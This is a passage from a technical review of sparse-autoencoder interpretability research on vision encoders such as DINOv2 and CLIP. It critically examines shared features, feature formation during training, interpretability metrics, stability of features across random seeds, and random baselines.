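For depth, the team measured how each of the top 100 features responded to altered images. One alteration blurred away shadows, another smoothed surfaces while keeping edges, and another kept mainly the lines of the scene. The features formed three groups, which responded to converging lines, to shadows and gradual changes in light, and to sudden changes in texture. People use similar cues to judge depth from a single picture. Some features fitted more than one group, however. The researchers had also designed the alterations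 to separate cues like these, so the experiment could easily have missed cues they didn't think of.

Fel and colleagues also checked which tokens each feature was active on. Only one feature was active only on the CLS token, while hundreds were active only on the registers. The register features they inspected represented properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur and wide-angle distortion. Varma and colleagues, by contrast, linked register features mostly to objects and other high-level concepts. The two results may be compatible, because Varma and colleagues studied a smaller model and included features that are also active on other tokens. Fel and colleagues found three more features that were active throughout the dataset and encoded whether a token lay on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image.

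Some features came in pairs that pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, such as white and black shirts or vertical and horizontal lines. Because a feature's activation can't be negative, the autoencoder needs two features to describe the two ends of one scale. Counting features therefore overstates how many separate properties the model represents. Fel and colleagues suspect that concepts in DINOv2 are regions of the activation space rather than single directions.

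### Features that several encoders share

Separate dictionaries make it difficult to tell whether two encoders have the same feature. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary of 6,144 features for three models at once: DINOv2, SigLIP (which, like CLIP, learns from images and captions) and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet. Each model has its own encoder and its own set of directions, but all three share the list of activations. At every training step, the procedure picks one model i at random, encodes its activations and tries to rebuild the activations of all three:

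```
z    = TopK( W_enc⁽ⁱ⁾ (x⁽ⁱ⁾ − b⁽ⁱ⁾) )
loss = Σ_j ‖ x⁽ʲ⁾ − D⁽ʲ⁾ z ‖
```

Feature 3152, for instance, should then respond to yellow in each model. The autoencoder explained between 59% and 77% of the variance when it reconstructed a model's activations from themselves, and between 25% and 45% when it reconstructed them from another model's activations. The three models evidently share a good deal, but most of the variance in each can't be reconstructed from the others, at least with this dictionary.

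To find out which features are shared, the team counted how often each feature was active in each of the three models, then computed the entropy of the models' shares of that count, scaled to a maximum of 1. A feature scores 1 if it is equally frequent in all three models, and ln 2 / ln 3, or 0.63, if it is equally frequent in two and absent from the third. The scores peaked at about 1 and 0.6, which fits one group of features shared by all three models and another shared mainly by two. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 features were in the peak at 1.

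A feature can be active equally often in all three models but on different patches. The team therefore took the 1,000 features that contributed most to each model's reconstruction and measured what share of their activations coincided in all three models. The average was 34% for SigLIP, 33% for the ImageNet classifier and 27% for DINOv2. For the roughly 100 of these features with the most overlap, the share was 50% to 80%.

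Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important features are also the most universal, citing a correlation of 0.63 between a feature's importance and the number of times it was active in all three models at once. Some of this correlation is automatic, because a feature that is active more often has more chances to be active in all three models at once and also has a higher average activation, which is how the team measured importance. The training method also favours shared features, because a feature that helps to rebuild three models' activations reduces the loss more than one that helps to rebuild a single model's.

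The team also trained an ordinary autoencoder on each model and looked for matching directions. Counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match, they found counterparts for 23% of the shared dictionary's features in SigLIP, 26% in DINOv2 and 38% in the ImageNet classifier. They take the low figures as a sign that joint training finds concepts that ordinary training misses. But ordinary autoencoders produce inconsistent features from one run to the next, as Fel and colleagues point out, so two ordinary dictionaries for the same model would probably show some of the same mismatch.

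The paper details eight shared features from the 100 most important, including blue, bolts, thin objects, the sky behind a bird, dogs' faces and the faces of animals in a group. It also describes features that were active in only one model. Those unique to DINOv2 responded to lines that converge on a vanishing point, tilted scenes, and the corners and top faces of boxes. Some unique to SigLIP responded both to a thing and to its written name.

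The geometric features agree well with the depth cues in Fel and colleagues' survey, although Thomas Fel and Matthew Kowal worked on both studies. Unlike CLIP, DINOv2 learns without captions. It may miss "accident" as a single concept, but it picks up facts about three-dimensional space that captions rarely mention.

### Does adapting CLIP create new features?

Researchers can make the same kind of comparison within one model, before and after adapting it to a new task. Lim and colleagues studied MaPLe, a method that adds a few learned tokens to the inputs of CLIP's image and text encoders without changing CLIP's weights, so they could use one dictionary for both versions. They compared the two on 11 datasets, training MaPLe on half of the classes in each.

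For every class, they listed the features that were most active before and after adaptation, using cutoffs based on the top 50 and top 100. This selection is systematic and needs no names for the features. Five of the datasets show the range of results for the classes used in training:

| Dataset | Strong before and after | Strong only before | Strong only after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
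|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food101 | 11.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 84.9% | 87.3% |
| ImageNet | 11.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 69.9% | 73.8% |
| Flowers102 | 10.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 56.3% | 88.1% |
| DTD (textures) | 8.9 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 53.1% | 75.2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 6.9 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 42.6% | 73.1% |

The feature counts are averages per class. On Flowers102, accuracy rose by 32 percentage points while the set of strong features barely changed. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly remaps existing concepts. On this reading, CLIP already detected the relevant petals and colours, and MaPLe connected them to the right flower names. This is plausible because MaPLe also adds tokens to the text encoder, so it can move the vector for a flower's name towards images that CLIP already represented well. The explanation also fits the results on flowers that MaPLe had not trained on, where accuracy fell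 from 69.3% to 68.4%.

An ablation experiment supports the same conclusion. The team rebuilt CLIP's layer 11 from only the few features that were most active for an image's true class, and MaPLe classified the images better than CLIP did with the same number of features. Choosing features by the true class gives away part of the answer, so either model's accuracy is hard to interpret on its own. The comparison between them is fairer because the features were chosen this way for both.

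Of the three datasets with the largest gains, however, only Flowers102 shows almost pure remapping. After adaptation, more than a third of the strong features on EuroSAT and about a sixth on DTD were new to the list. Lim and colleagues treat EuroSAT as the only real exception and suggest that adaptation may sometimes improve what the model perceives.

Even these features aren't strictly new. The dictionary came from the original CLIP, so every feature in it describes something that CLIP could already represent on some image. If adaptation had created an entirely new concept, this dictionary would have had no feature for it. A second autoencoder, trained on a version of MaPLe adapted to ImageNet, gave similar ablation results, but adaptation changed little on that dataset. A dictionary trained on the EuroSAT version would be a better place to look for such concepts.

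### When features form during training

If adaptation mostly reuses features, they must form earlier, while the encoder is learning. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) followed this process in ViT-Tiny, a small 12-layer model, in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*. They trained the model to classify ImageNet images for 300 epochs (passes through the training images). They then trained a separate autoencoder, with 960 features, on the CLS token for each of many combinations of epoch and layer.

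To follow a feature, they recorded its activation on 50,000 test images and looked for the same pattern at other epochs and layers. At each point, they applied the original autoencoder and also searched for the best match in the autoencoder trained there, then used the higher of the two correlations as the similarity. A feature "migrates" if the average layer at which it is detectable moves by more than one layer during training.

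Most migration happened early in training and towards earlier layers. Where it was strongest, features moved by an average of about 2.5 layers. Movement towards deeper layers was rare, peaking at 4% of features at any one combination of epoch and layer. The model seems to first compute some properties in later layers and then learn to extract them in earlier ones. Features in the deeper layers also stabilized earlier in training than those in the shallow layers. The CLS token may explain part of this, because it holds little information about the image in the first few layers.

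The features also became more specific. Järve and colleagues automatically labelled all the active features from selected layers. They counted a feature as class-specific if its activation for the top class was more than twice its activation for the next class. They counted it as a superclass feature if two to ten classes stood out and shared an immediate parent in the WordNet hierarchy.

| Epoch | Active features | Class-specific | Superclass | Other |
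|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 70 (8%) | 0 | 755 |
| 100 | 959 | 259 (27%) | 22 | 678 |
| 200 | 1,308 | 401 (31%) | 35 | 872 |
| 300 | 1,406 | 461 (33%) | 42 | 903 |

The team labelled every active feature in these layers, so the table shows what share of them match a class or a close family of classes, which a gallery of examples can't show. Even at the end of training, almost two thirds of the features matched neither. Some of these may represent colours, textures or parts that many classes share, and others may have no meaning a person would recognise. The dictionary's size also limits the result, since 960 features can't include one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

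Järve and colleagues trained the model only once, and with class labels, which directly reward class-specific features. CLIP and DINOv2 learn without such labels, so their features may form in a different order. The similarity measure, a rank correlation, compares mostly zeros because only about 32 of the 960 features are active on a typical image, and the researchers warn that such ties can distort the result. The general pattern of early movement followed by stability also appeared in a second model, which they trained on ten broad categories of ImageNet images.

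## Do the features match concepts that people recognise?

ImageNet's classes cover only some of the concepts people recognise, so researchers have also tried broader tests. They measure how similar the images that activate a feature are to each other, compare features with human labels for the same images, or check whether a language model can describe a feature well enough to predict where it will be active.

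### How alike are a feature's images?

Pach and colleagues proposed the MonoSemanticity score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. It is the average similarity between pairs of images, and pairs in which both images strongly activate the feature count for more. A separate image encoder, usually DINOv2, supplies the similarities:

```
s_nm  = cosine similarity of images n and m in DINOv2
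ã_n   = (a_n − min a) / (max a − min a)
score = Σ ã_n ã_m s_nm  /  Σ ã_n ã_m        (sums over all pairs n < m)
```

Here a_n is the feature's activation on image n, and the second line rescales the activations to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose a feature is active on only three images. Two are photographs of parrots, which activate it fully and have a similarity of 0.8 to each other. The third shows a ruler, which activates it a fifth as strongly and has a similarity of 0 to both parrots. The pair of parrots has a weight of 1 and each mixed pair has a weight of 0.2, so the score is 0.8 / 1.4 = 0.57. If the ruler activated the feature fully, the score would be 0.8 / 3 = 0.27.

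The formula printed in an early version of the paper divided by the number of image pairs instead of the total weight. For a feature fully active on 10 of 50,000 images, all with a similarity of 0.9 to each other, that formula would give a score of about 0.00000003 instead of 0.9. The published version corrects it. *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also describes the original algorithm as computing the weighted average, and the reported scores go up to 1.00, which would hardly be possible with the earlier formula.

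Pach and colleagues scored autoencoders trained on CLIP's representations of whole images. Even when the dictionary had no more features than CLIP's output has dimensions, about 90% of the features scored higher than the original neurons. The best feature in that dictionary scored 0.82, compared with 0.01 for the best neuron.

To test whether people agree with the score, the team showed crowd workers two grids of 16 images, each showing the images that most strongly activated one feature or neuron, and asked, "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" The 71 workers answered 1,000 questions, with three answers collected for each. The majority chose the set with the higher score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6%, close to chance, when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and rose to 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

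Most features don't differ by that much. In one of the better dictionaries, the scores averaged 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.19, so two features chosen at random would typically differ by about 0.2. For gaps between 0.1 and 0.3, the workers agreed with the score about two-thirds of the time. The score can therefore separate very coherent features from muddled ones, but it ranks the features in between only roughly. The workers also judged only how similar the images were and were not asked to name what the images had in common.

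### What the score rewards

The comparison with neurons is weaker evidence than it looks. In CLIP's final output, the neurons scored 0.0135 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.0002. They are unlikely to all be equally unfocused, and the rescaling is a more likely cause. A neuron has both negative and positive values, so an unrelated image falls somewhere in the middle of the range, perhaps at 0.5 after rescaling. Each of the 1.25 billion pairs among 50,000 images then counts towards the score, which ends up close to the average similarity of the whole collection, whatever the neuron's strongest images show. The neurons' scores were again almost identical, at about 0.48, when the team measured similarity with CLIP instead of DINOv2.

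A sparse feature is zero on most images, which removes them from the calculation. Sparsity alone should therefore raise the score of any unit whose strongest images are somewhat alike. The team's own figures for CLIP's final output fit this:

| Active features per image | Variance explained | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 61% | 0.19 |
| 20 | 67% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 75% | 0.07 |

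Pach and colleagues interpret the same trend as a sign that stricter sparsity separates concepts better. Both explanations may be right, but we can't distinguish between them using the score.

The score also tends to be higher for narrow concepts. The team trained a Matryoshka autoencoder, whose first features have to be general, on photographs of plants and animals. The first three features had an average score of 0.06, compared with 0.24 for the last and most specialised group. A feature for birds can score lower than an equally monosemantic one for robins because pictures of birds look less alike.

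In the widest dictionaries, the best features scored 1.00 and the worst about −0.1, while the average score dropped. Features that are active on very few images would produce such extremes, because the score of a feature active on only two images is the similarity between those two.

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues found a way to compute the score without comparing every pair. If h_n is the encoder's vector for image n, scaled to length one, then

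```
Σ ã_n ã_m s_nm  =  ½ ( ‖Σ ã_n h_n‖² − Σ ã_n² )
```

The left side runs over all pairs of images, but each sum on the right needs only one pass through the images. Using the right side cut the computing time for 50,000 images from 19 minutes to about a second. This made the score fast enough to use during training, as an extra term in the loss. Adding this term raised the average score of one autoencoder on CLIP from 0.36 to 0.51, while the variance explained fell only from 78.6% to 78.1%.

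If an autoencoder was trained to raise a score, a high score is weak evidence that its features have improved in any other way. The team therefore also measured class purity, the share of a feature's images that belong to the most common class among them. Class purity improved for every combination of encoder and autoencoder, in one case from 0.15 to 0.72. Like the training score, it rewards narrow features, but it relies on human labels instead of similarity measured by an encoder.

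Their paper also shows how a gallery can mislead. Without the extra term, one feature's strongest images all had to do with polar bears and ice, but its weaker ones included sports and food. The crowd workers in the earlier study saw only the 16 strongest images.

### Comparing features with human annotations

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, started with concepts that people had already labelled in two collections of photographs. CUB has 312 attributes of birds, such as a striped breast or a cone-shaped bill, and COCO has 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes. For each concept, the team looked for features that were active on the images labelled with it.

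They counted a feature as active whenever its activation was above zero and measured the fit with the F1 score. This combines precision (the share of the feature's images that have the attribute) with recall (the share of the attribute's images on which the feature is active):

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

A single feature may cover only part of a concept, so the method can also combine several. Suppose that images 1 to 4 show a bird with a striped breast and image 5 does not:

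| | Active on images | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1, 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Feature B | 3, 4, 5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| A or B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The method, called Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, first picks the feature with the best fit, here A, using a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision. It then crosses off images 1 and 2 and picks the feature that best fits the remaining two, which is B. It stops when adding another feature no longer improves the group's F1 score, or when the group reaches a maximum size, normally three features. Groups matched the annotations better than single features for every type of autoencoder.

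A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a feature that matches a concept by chance. The team corrected for this by subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder with random weights.

Even after training, the bird features performed much worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers, one for each attribute, trained with labels on the same CLIP vectors. The labels give the probes an advantage, but their success still shows that the vectors contain information about the attributes that the autoencoders did not isolate in a few features.

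Some of the shortfall comes from the annotations. For "striped breast", the matched features found birds with stripes that the annotators had not always marked. For "orange upperparts", they picked out orange birds, several of which were orange underneath. Purple underparts were so rare that the autoencoder seems never to have learned a feature for them.

The matching looks for features that fit each concept, but doesn't check whether each feature fits a concept. With 80 objects and at most three features for each, at most 240 of the 4,096 features in a COCO dictionary are matched. The rest may represent textures or backgrounds that nobody annotated, or nothing recognisable, and the matching score would be the same in either case.

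### Testing features with edited images

A feature can match an attribute for the wrong reason. In a dictionary with 2,048 features, the four images that most strongly activated the best match for COCO's "sports ball" all showed tennis, but one had no visible ball. Since balls and tennis courts usually appear together, the annotations alone aren't enough to determine which one the feature detects.

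Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator, Flux2, to edit images and make pairs that differ in one respect. For synCUB, they changed one attribute of a bird, such as its breast pattern from solid to spotted, and kept its pose and background the same. For synCOCO, they removed every instance of one kind of object from a scene. After checking the results, they kept 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes.

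The measure, called TAPAScore, records whether the matched features switch on or off:

```
response  = (any matched feature active after the edit)
            − (any matched feature active before)             → 1, 0 or −1
TAPAScore = average response for the added attribute
            − average response for the removed attribute
```

Suppose 100 images are edited from solid to spotted. If the features for "spotted" switch on in 60 pairs and off in 10, their average response is 0.5. If the features for "solid" switch off in 45 pairs and on in 5, their average is −0.4. The TAPAScore is the difference between the two averages, 0.9. The maximum is 2 for synCUB and 1 for synCOCO, where the edits only remove things. A tennis feature would score badly on an edit that removes the ball, because the court that remains would still activate it.

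The edits aren't perfect. The researchers inspected every scene pair they kept, but only the bird pairs that an automatic check had flagged. They rejected about 11% of a sample of the unflagged bird pairs. Features matched to attributes that an edit should not have changed also switched on or off 21% of the time for birds and 12% for scenes. Some of this is expected, since one feature for yellow may respond to both a yellow head and a yellow throat.

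The team then compared the trained autoencoders with two controls, the untrained autoencoder and random activations. The matching score was clearly lower in both controls, and the TAPAScore was almost zero. These are good signs for the trained features. A search through thousands of random units would also find some matches, but those matches would not respond correctly to the edits.

MonoSemanticity scores barely differed between the trained autoencoders and either control. Klotz and colleagues had averaged the scores over whole dictionaries, and they acknowledge that the measure was not designed for this. The average also included dictionaries of only 128 features, of which 32 were active on each image. A feature that is active on a quarter of all images will score close to the average similarity of the collection, which is high in CUB because every image shows a bird. The result is a good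 reason not to judge an autoencoder by its average score, but it is less of a problem for comparing individual features, as the crowd workers did.

Dictionary size affected the two new measures differently. On bird images, the matching score of TopK autoencoders on CLIP kept rising up to 2,048 features, while their TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, matching improved up to about 512 to 1,024 features and then levelled off. Beyond that, the TAPAScore fell for TopK and BatchTopK, and at 4,096 features it also fell for JumpReLU. Matryoshka autoencoders improved up to 2,048 features, though from a lower level. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderately sized dictionaries.

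That advice may not apply to the dictionaries in most other studies, which are far larger. The largest dictionary tested had 4,096 features, a twelfth of the 49,152 that Lim and colleagues used. The bird autoencoders also had only about 6,000 training images, and two of the designs reconstructed new images less accurately as the dictionary grew, which suggests overfitting. Overfitting can't fully explain the drop in TAPAScore, because on COCO the score fell while reconstruction kept improving. With DINOv2 in place of CLIP, the declines were milder, and on birds the Matryoshka autoencoders did best at the largest sizes.

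Klotz and colleagues call a good TAPAScore evidence of causal alignment. Their experiment shows that changing the picture changes the feature. But they never alter the feature directly, so the experiment can't show whether CLIP's output depends on the feature.

### Can a language model predict the feature?

Annotations cover only the concepts that somebody thought to write down. A language model can propose a description for any feature, and its predictions then serve as a test of that description. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI devised this method for text in 2023. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted it to images by turning the images into words first:

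1. LLaVA writes a caption for each cell of a 4 × 4 grid laid over the image.
2. Another language model, from Google's Gemma family, receives the captions for five images that strongly activate the feature, along with the activation in each cell on a scale from 0 to 10. It writes a one-sentence explanation.
3. Gemma then receives this explanation and the captions for ten other images, five that strongly activate the feature and five random ones, and predicts the activation in all 160 cells.
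4. The autointerpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

One feature from a dictionary for DINOv2 was explained as responding to green vegetation, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with the true values. Correlation ignores differences of scale, so predicting 9 for several cells where the true value was 5 did not lower it. The explanation also failed to account for one of the cells shown to Gemma in the second step, which contained only sky but had an activation of 6, higher than the 5 for a cell full of grass.

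When the researchers shuffled the captions, the average score for this dictionary fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depend on what the captions describe. The neurons in DINOv2's final layer averaged 0.28 under the same scoring procedure. The features' advantage over neurons is smaller here than on the MonoSemanticity score, but this measure doesn't automatically give sparse units higher scores.

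The check against human judgement was small. Participants studied two features, one for branches and one for water, and then predicted their activations on new images, as Gemma had done. After the team excluded people whose explanations were vague or missing, 16 remained. Across 14 images, Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with theirs (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), so people tended to predict well on the same images as Gemma. With only two features, the study can't show that people would find high-scoring features easier to understand than low-scoring ones.

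Chiaburu and colleagues then computed this score and six other measures for 27 combinations of encoder, autoencoder and image collection. The measures mostly disagreed. Only three of the 21 pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those correlations had the opposite sign to the one the theory predicts. The team concludes that no single measure of this kind is enough to establish that features are interpretable.

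The conclusion is reasonable, but these autoencoders are a poor test of it, because most of them were hardly sparse. Each had 12,288 features:

| Autoencoder | Active features per patch | Share of the dictionary | Average autointerpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 6,150 | 50% | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| TopK | about 2,400 | 20% | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Matching Pursuit | 100 | 0.8% | 0.28 to 0.43 |

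The Matching Pursuit design chooses one feature at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next. It is the only one of the three designs that is about as sparse as other vision autoencoders, many of which have 20 to 64 active features. It also had the highest scores on two of the three image collections for both DINOv2 and the ordinary vision transformer. Sparsity can't be the only influence on the scores, since the TopK features scored lower than the much denser ReLU ones.

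The disagreement with the MonoSemanticity score is even less informative. Chiaburu and colleagues used the early formula, which divides by the number of image pairs and so automatically gives sparse features low scores. For DINOv2 on birds, the average was 0.050 with the ReLU autoencoder, 0.022 with TopK and 0.009 with Matching Pursuit, which matches their order from most to least dense. The raw neurons, which are denser still, scored higher than the features. These numbers can't be compared with those of Pach and colleagues, and we can't tell from them whether the two scores would agree under the corrected formula.

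### How much of a dictionary is recognisable?

The controls make it very unlikely that all the matches are accidental. Some features in trained dictionaries respond when a concept that people have named appears in a picture or disappears from it.

It is much less certain how common such features are. The annotations in COCO cover at most 6% of the features in the largest dictionary. Chiaburu and colleagues scored only the 200 features with the highest average activation, which are less than 2% of their dictionary. Pach and colleagues scored whole dictionaries, but the average scores were around 0.2 or lower. In that range, people's judgments about which of two features is more coherent often differ from the scores.

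A low score is also only weak evidence that a feature is meaningless. A feature for the colour blue would have a low MonoSemanticity score, because DINOv2 gives blue cars and blue birds dissimilar embeddings. It would have no match in COCO, because the annotations list only objects. Yet anyone who saw the images that activate it would probably recognise the concept, and a language model could predict when the feature activates from captions that mention colour.

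## Do the features belong to the model or to the training run?

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights, which are set by a seed. If its features belong to the model, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations with a different seed should find them again. If it finds different ones, a feature that looks meaningful may reflect only one of many ways to divide up those activations.

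### Training the same autoencoder twice

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran this test on language models. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on an MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They compared the dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature with exactly one feature in the other dictionary to maximize the average cosine similarity of the pairs. They matched the encoder weights and the decoder directions separately, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. This threshold is fairly demanding, because two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04.

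Only 42% of the features were shared. The share was 30% in a dictionary of 131,000 features for Meta's Llama 3 8B. When the team trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Many of the unmatched features were easy to describe, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A good description is therefore weak evidence that a feature will reappear.

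Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to recur in another run. They found that stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while individual unstable features contributed little. As a group, however, the unstable features reflected low-dimensional subspaces that did recur, so two runs may learn the same subspace but represent it with different features.

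Vision autoencoders have the same problem. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) matched dictionaries for DINOv2 in a similar way and reported the average similarity of the pairs, where 1 means identical dictionaries. TopK autoencoders scored 0.54, and ReLU autoencoders with a sparsity penalty scored 0.71. As a first approximation, the team takes a score near 0.5 to mean that half the concepts survive and half are new. But the average could be the same if every feature changed somewhat.

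### Archetypal autoencoders

Their remedy is to keep the directions close to real activations. An ordinary autoencoder can place a direction anywhere in the space, including where no image ever produces an activation. In an archetypal autoencoder, every direction is a mixture of data points:

```
D = W C + Λ

C:  32,000 cluster centres that summarise the activations
W:  mixing weights; each row has no negative entries and sums to 1
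Λ:  a small correction, with its size limited by δ
```

A row of W that begins 0.7, 0.3 and is zero elsewhere gives a direction that is 70% the first cluster centre and 30% the second. All such mixtures form the convex hull of the cluster centres. Cluster centres are averages and miss the most extreme activations, so the correction Λ lets a direction move slightly outside the hull.

On DINOv2, this raised the stability score from 0.54 to 0.93 and lowered the variance explained only from 89.5% to 89.3%. Older dictionary learning methods were about as stable but explained at most 67% of the variance. Fel and colleagues used an archetypal dictionary for this reason in their 32,000-feature survey of DINOv2.

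Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found a simpler explanation for the gain. The standard implementation starts every direction at a cluster centre, and the cluster centres are the same in every run. The dictionaries are therefore identical before training begins. To separate the constraint from the starting point, Brzozowski and Chung adapted the original team's example code, which uses DINOv2 patch tokens from photographs of rabbits:

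| Autoencoder | Starting directions | Average distance between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Random | 0.433 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal | Cluster centres | 0.243 | 54.2% |
| TopK | Cluster centres | 0.068 | 57.0% |

The distance is one minus the cosine similarity, so lower means more stable. An ordinary TopK autoencoder that started from the cluster centres was more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructed the activations better.

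A more direct test is to train archetypal autoencoders from different random starts and see whether they converge. Brzozowski and Chung did this only on Pythia-160M, with a slightly different distance measure. In that test, the archetypal constraint slowed convergence. The archetypal dictionaries started 0.88 apart and ended at 0.35, while ordinary TopK dictionaries ended at 0.17.

These experiments cover one class of images and one layer of a small language model, and other settings might favour the constraint. Regardless of their results, the original stability scores compare runs that start from the same dictionary, so they aren't evidence that independent runs would find the same features. A fixed start is still convenient because, like a published dictionary, it lets everyone refer to the same features.

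Archetypal dictionaries also did better on two tests that don't involve stability. For a vision transformer trained to classify images, the feature closest to each class direction had an average similarity of 0.50, compared with 0.29 for TopK. On collages of four objects, single features identified the objects in DINOv2's activations with 94% accuracy, compared with 81%. Starting from cluster centres may explain some of these gains too.

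### Does an ablation carry over to another dictionary?

Similar directions don't guarantee similar effects, because two features can point the same way but be active on different patches. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what happens when a researcher removes each one. Li ablated a feature in one layer of an image encoder and recorded the change in every output token, then did the same with the feature's match from another seed:

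```
error = ‖change from match − change from feature‖²  /  ‖change from feature‖²
```

Both sums run over the same 500 images. An ablation "carries over" if the error is at most 0.25. A match that changes the output in the right direction but only half as much has an error of 0.25, and one that leaves the output unchanged has an error of 1.

Li trained five autoencoders in each of three settings and tested 2,560 matched pairs per setting:

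| Encoder and layer | Features in dictionary | Active per token | Pairs with both similarities above 0.7 | Ablation carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 20% | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 52% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 79% | 70% |

None of the ablations carried over when Li shuffled the matches, or when the other autoencoder's directions were random and stayed fixed during training. The agreement between trained dictionaries is therefore real but far from complete. In DINOv2, ablations carried over to all four other dictionaries for only 8% of the sampled features in layer 6, compared with 58% in layer 11.

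Dictionary size explains part of the difference between layers. In a preliminary setting with 6,144 features on DINOv2's layer 11, 41% of ablations carried over, so doubling the dictionary lowered that share by almost 30 percentage points. The rest of the difference could come from depth, the much denser activations in layer 6, or both. Li trained each autoencoder on only 4,000 images. More data might raise all these shares, since longer training increased the overlap on Pythia.

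At layer 6, 41% of the pairs with similar encoder weights and directions still failed the test. A formula for the error at the edited layer itself, before the later layers run, shows how this can happen:

```
layer error = 1 + r² − 2 r c ρ

c = cosine similarity of the two directions
ρ = cosine similarity of the two features' activations across tokens
r = overall strength of the match's activations relative to the feature's
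```

Suppose two features are equally strong (r = 1) and point almost the same way (c = 0.95), but their activations have a similarity of only 0.5. The layer error is then 1 + 1 − 0.95 = 1.05, so removing the match is no better than removing nothing.

Failures might also occur because one feature corresponds to several in the other dictionary. Li tested this by fitting a weighted combination of all the other dictionary's features to each feature's contribution. This raised the number of successful pairs in the best setting only slightly, from 1,790 to 1,852. The small gain doesn't rule out the shared subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues describe. If two dictionaries divide the same plane along different boundaries, no fixed weighting of whole features from one will reproduce a single feature from the other.

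### How well do random dictionaries score?

Disagreement between seeds would matter less if the usual measures could identify the better dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that they can. The paper first tests four autoencoder designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with some directions much more common than others. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

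The team then trained autoencoders on language models while holding parts of them at or near their random starting values. These are the results for a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B with 160 active features:

| Version | Variance explained | Accuracy at detecting a concept with one feature | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
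| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Language models could also describe the features almost as well when the directions stayed near their random start, with a score of 0.88 compared with 0.90.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders, but this conclusion relies on choosing the best baseline for each measure. No single baseline matched the trained autoencoders on every measure. In their tests across several models and layers, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained and in about two thirds of the comparisons for detection and editing.

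The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. A unit-length direction can meet this requirement by combining 0.8 of its start with 0.6 of any perpendicular direction. It can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a real concept, whereas a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically reaches about 0.02. The versions with fully fixed parts are a cleaner test. They reconstruct much less but detect concepts surprisingly well, since some of the 73,728 features will fit almost any concept.

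Most of these tests could be run on image encoders. Researchers can measure reconstruction in the same way, detect labelled concepts with single features, and have a language model describe features from captions. The editing test is an exception because it relies on changing text completions, such as the country in which a language model places Paris.

The team's own vision experiment compared Joseph and colleagues' trained CLIP autoencoders with completely untrained ones by eye, without scores. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. Klotz and colleagues' edited images are better evidence for vision, because trained features responded correctly to the edits and untrained ones did not. However, an untrained autoencoder is an easier baseline to beat than one with only its directions fixed.

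Li's random-direction control is a stronger baseline, though the available comparison covers only reconstruction. On layer 6 of DINOv2, it explained 81.5% of the variance, compared with 89.5% for the trained autoencoders, and used about twice as many active features. Training clearly improves reconstruction, but random directions can still explain most of the variance if enough features are active.

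### Regions instead of directions

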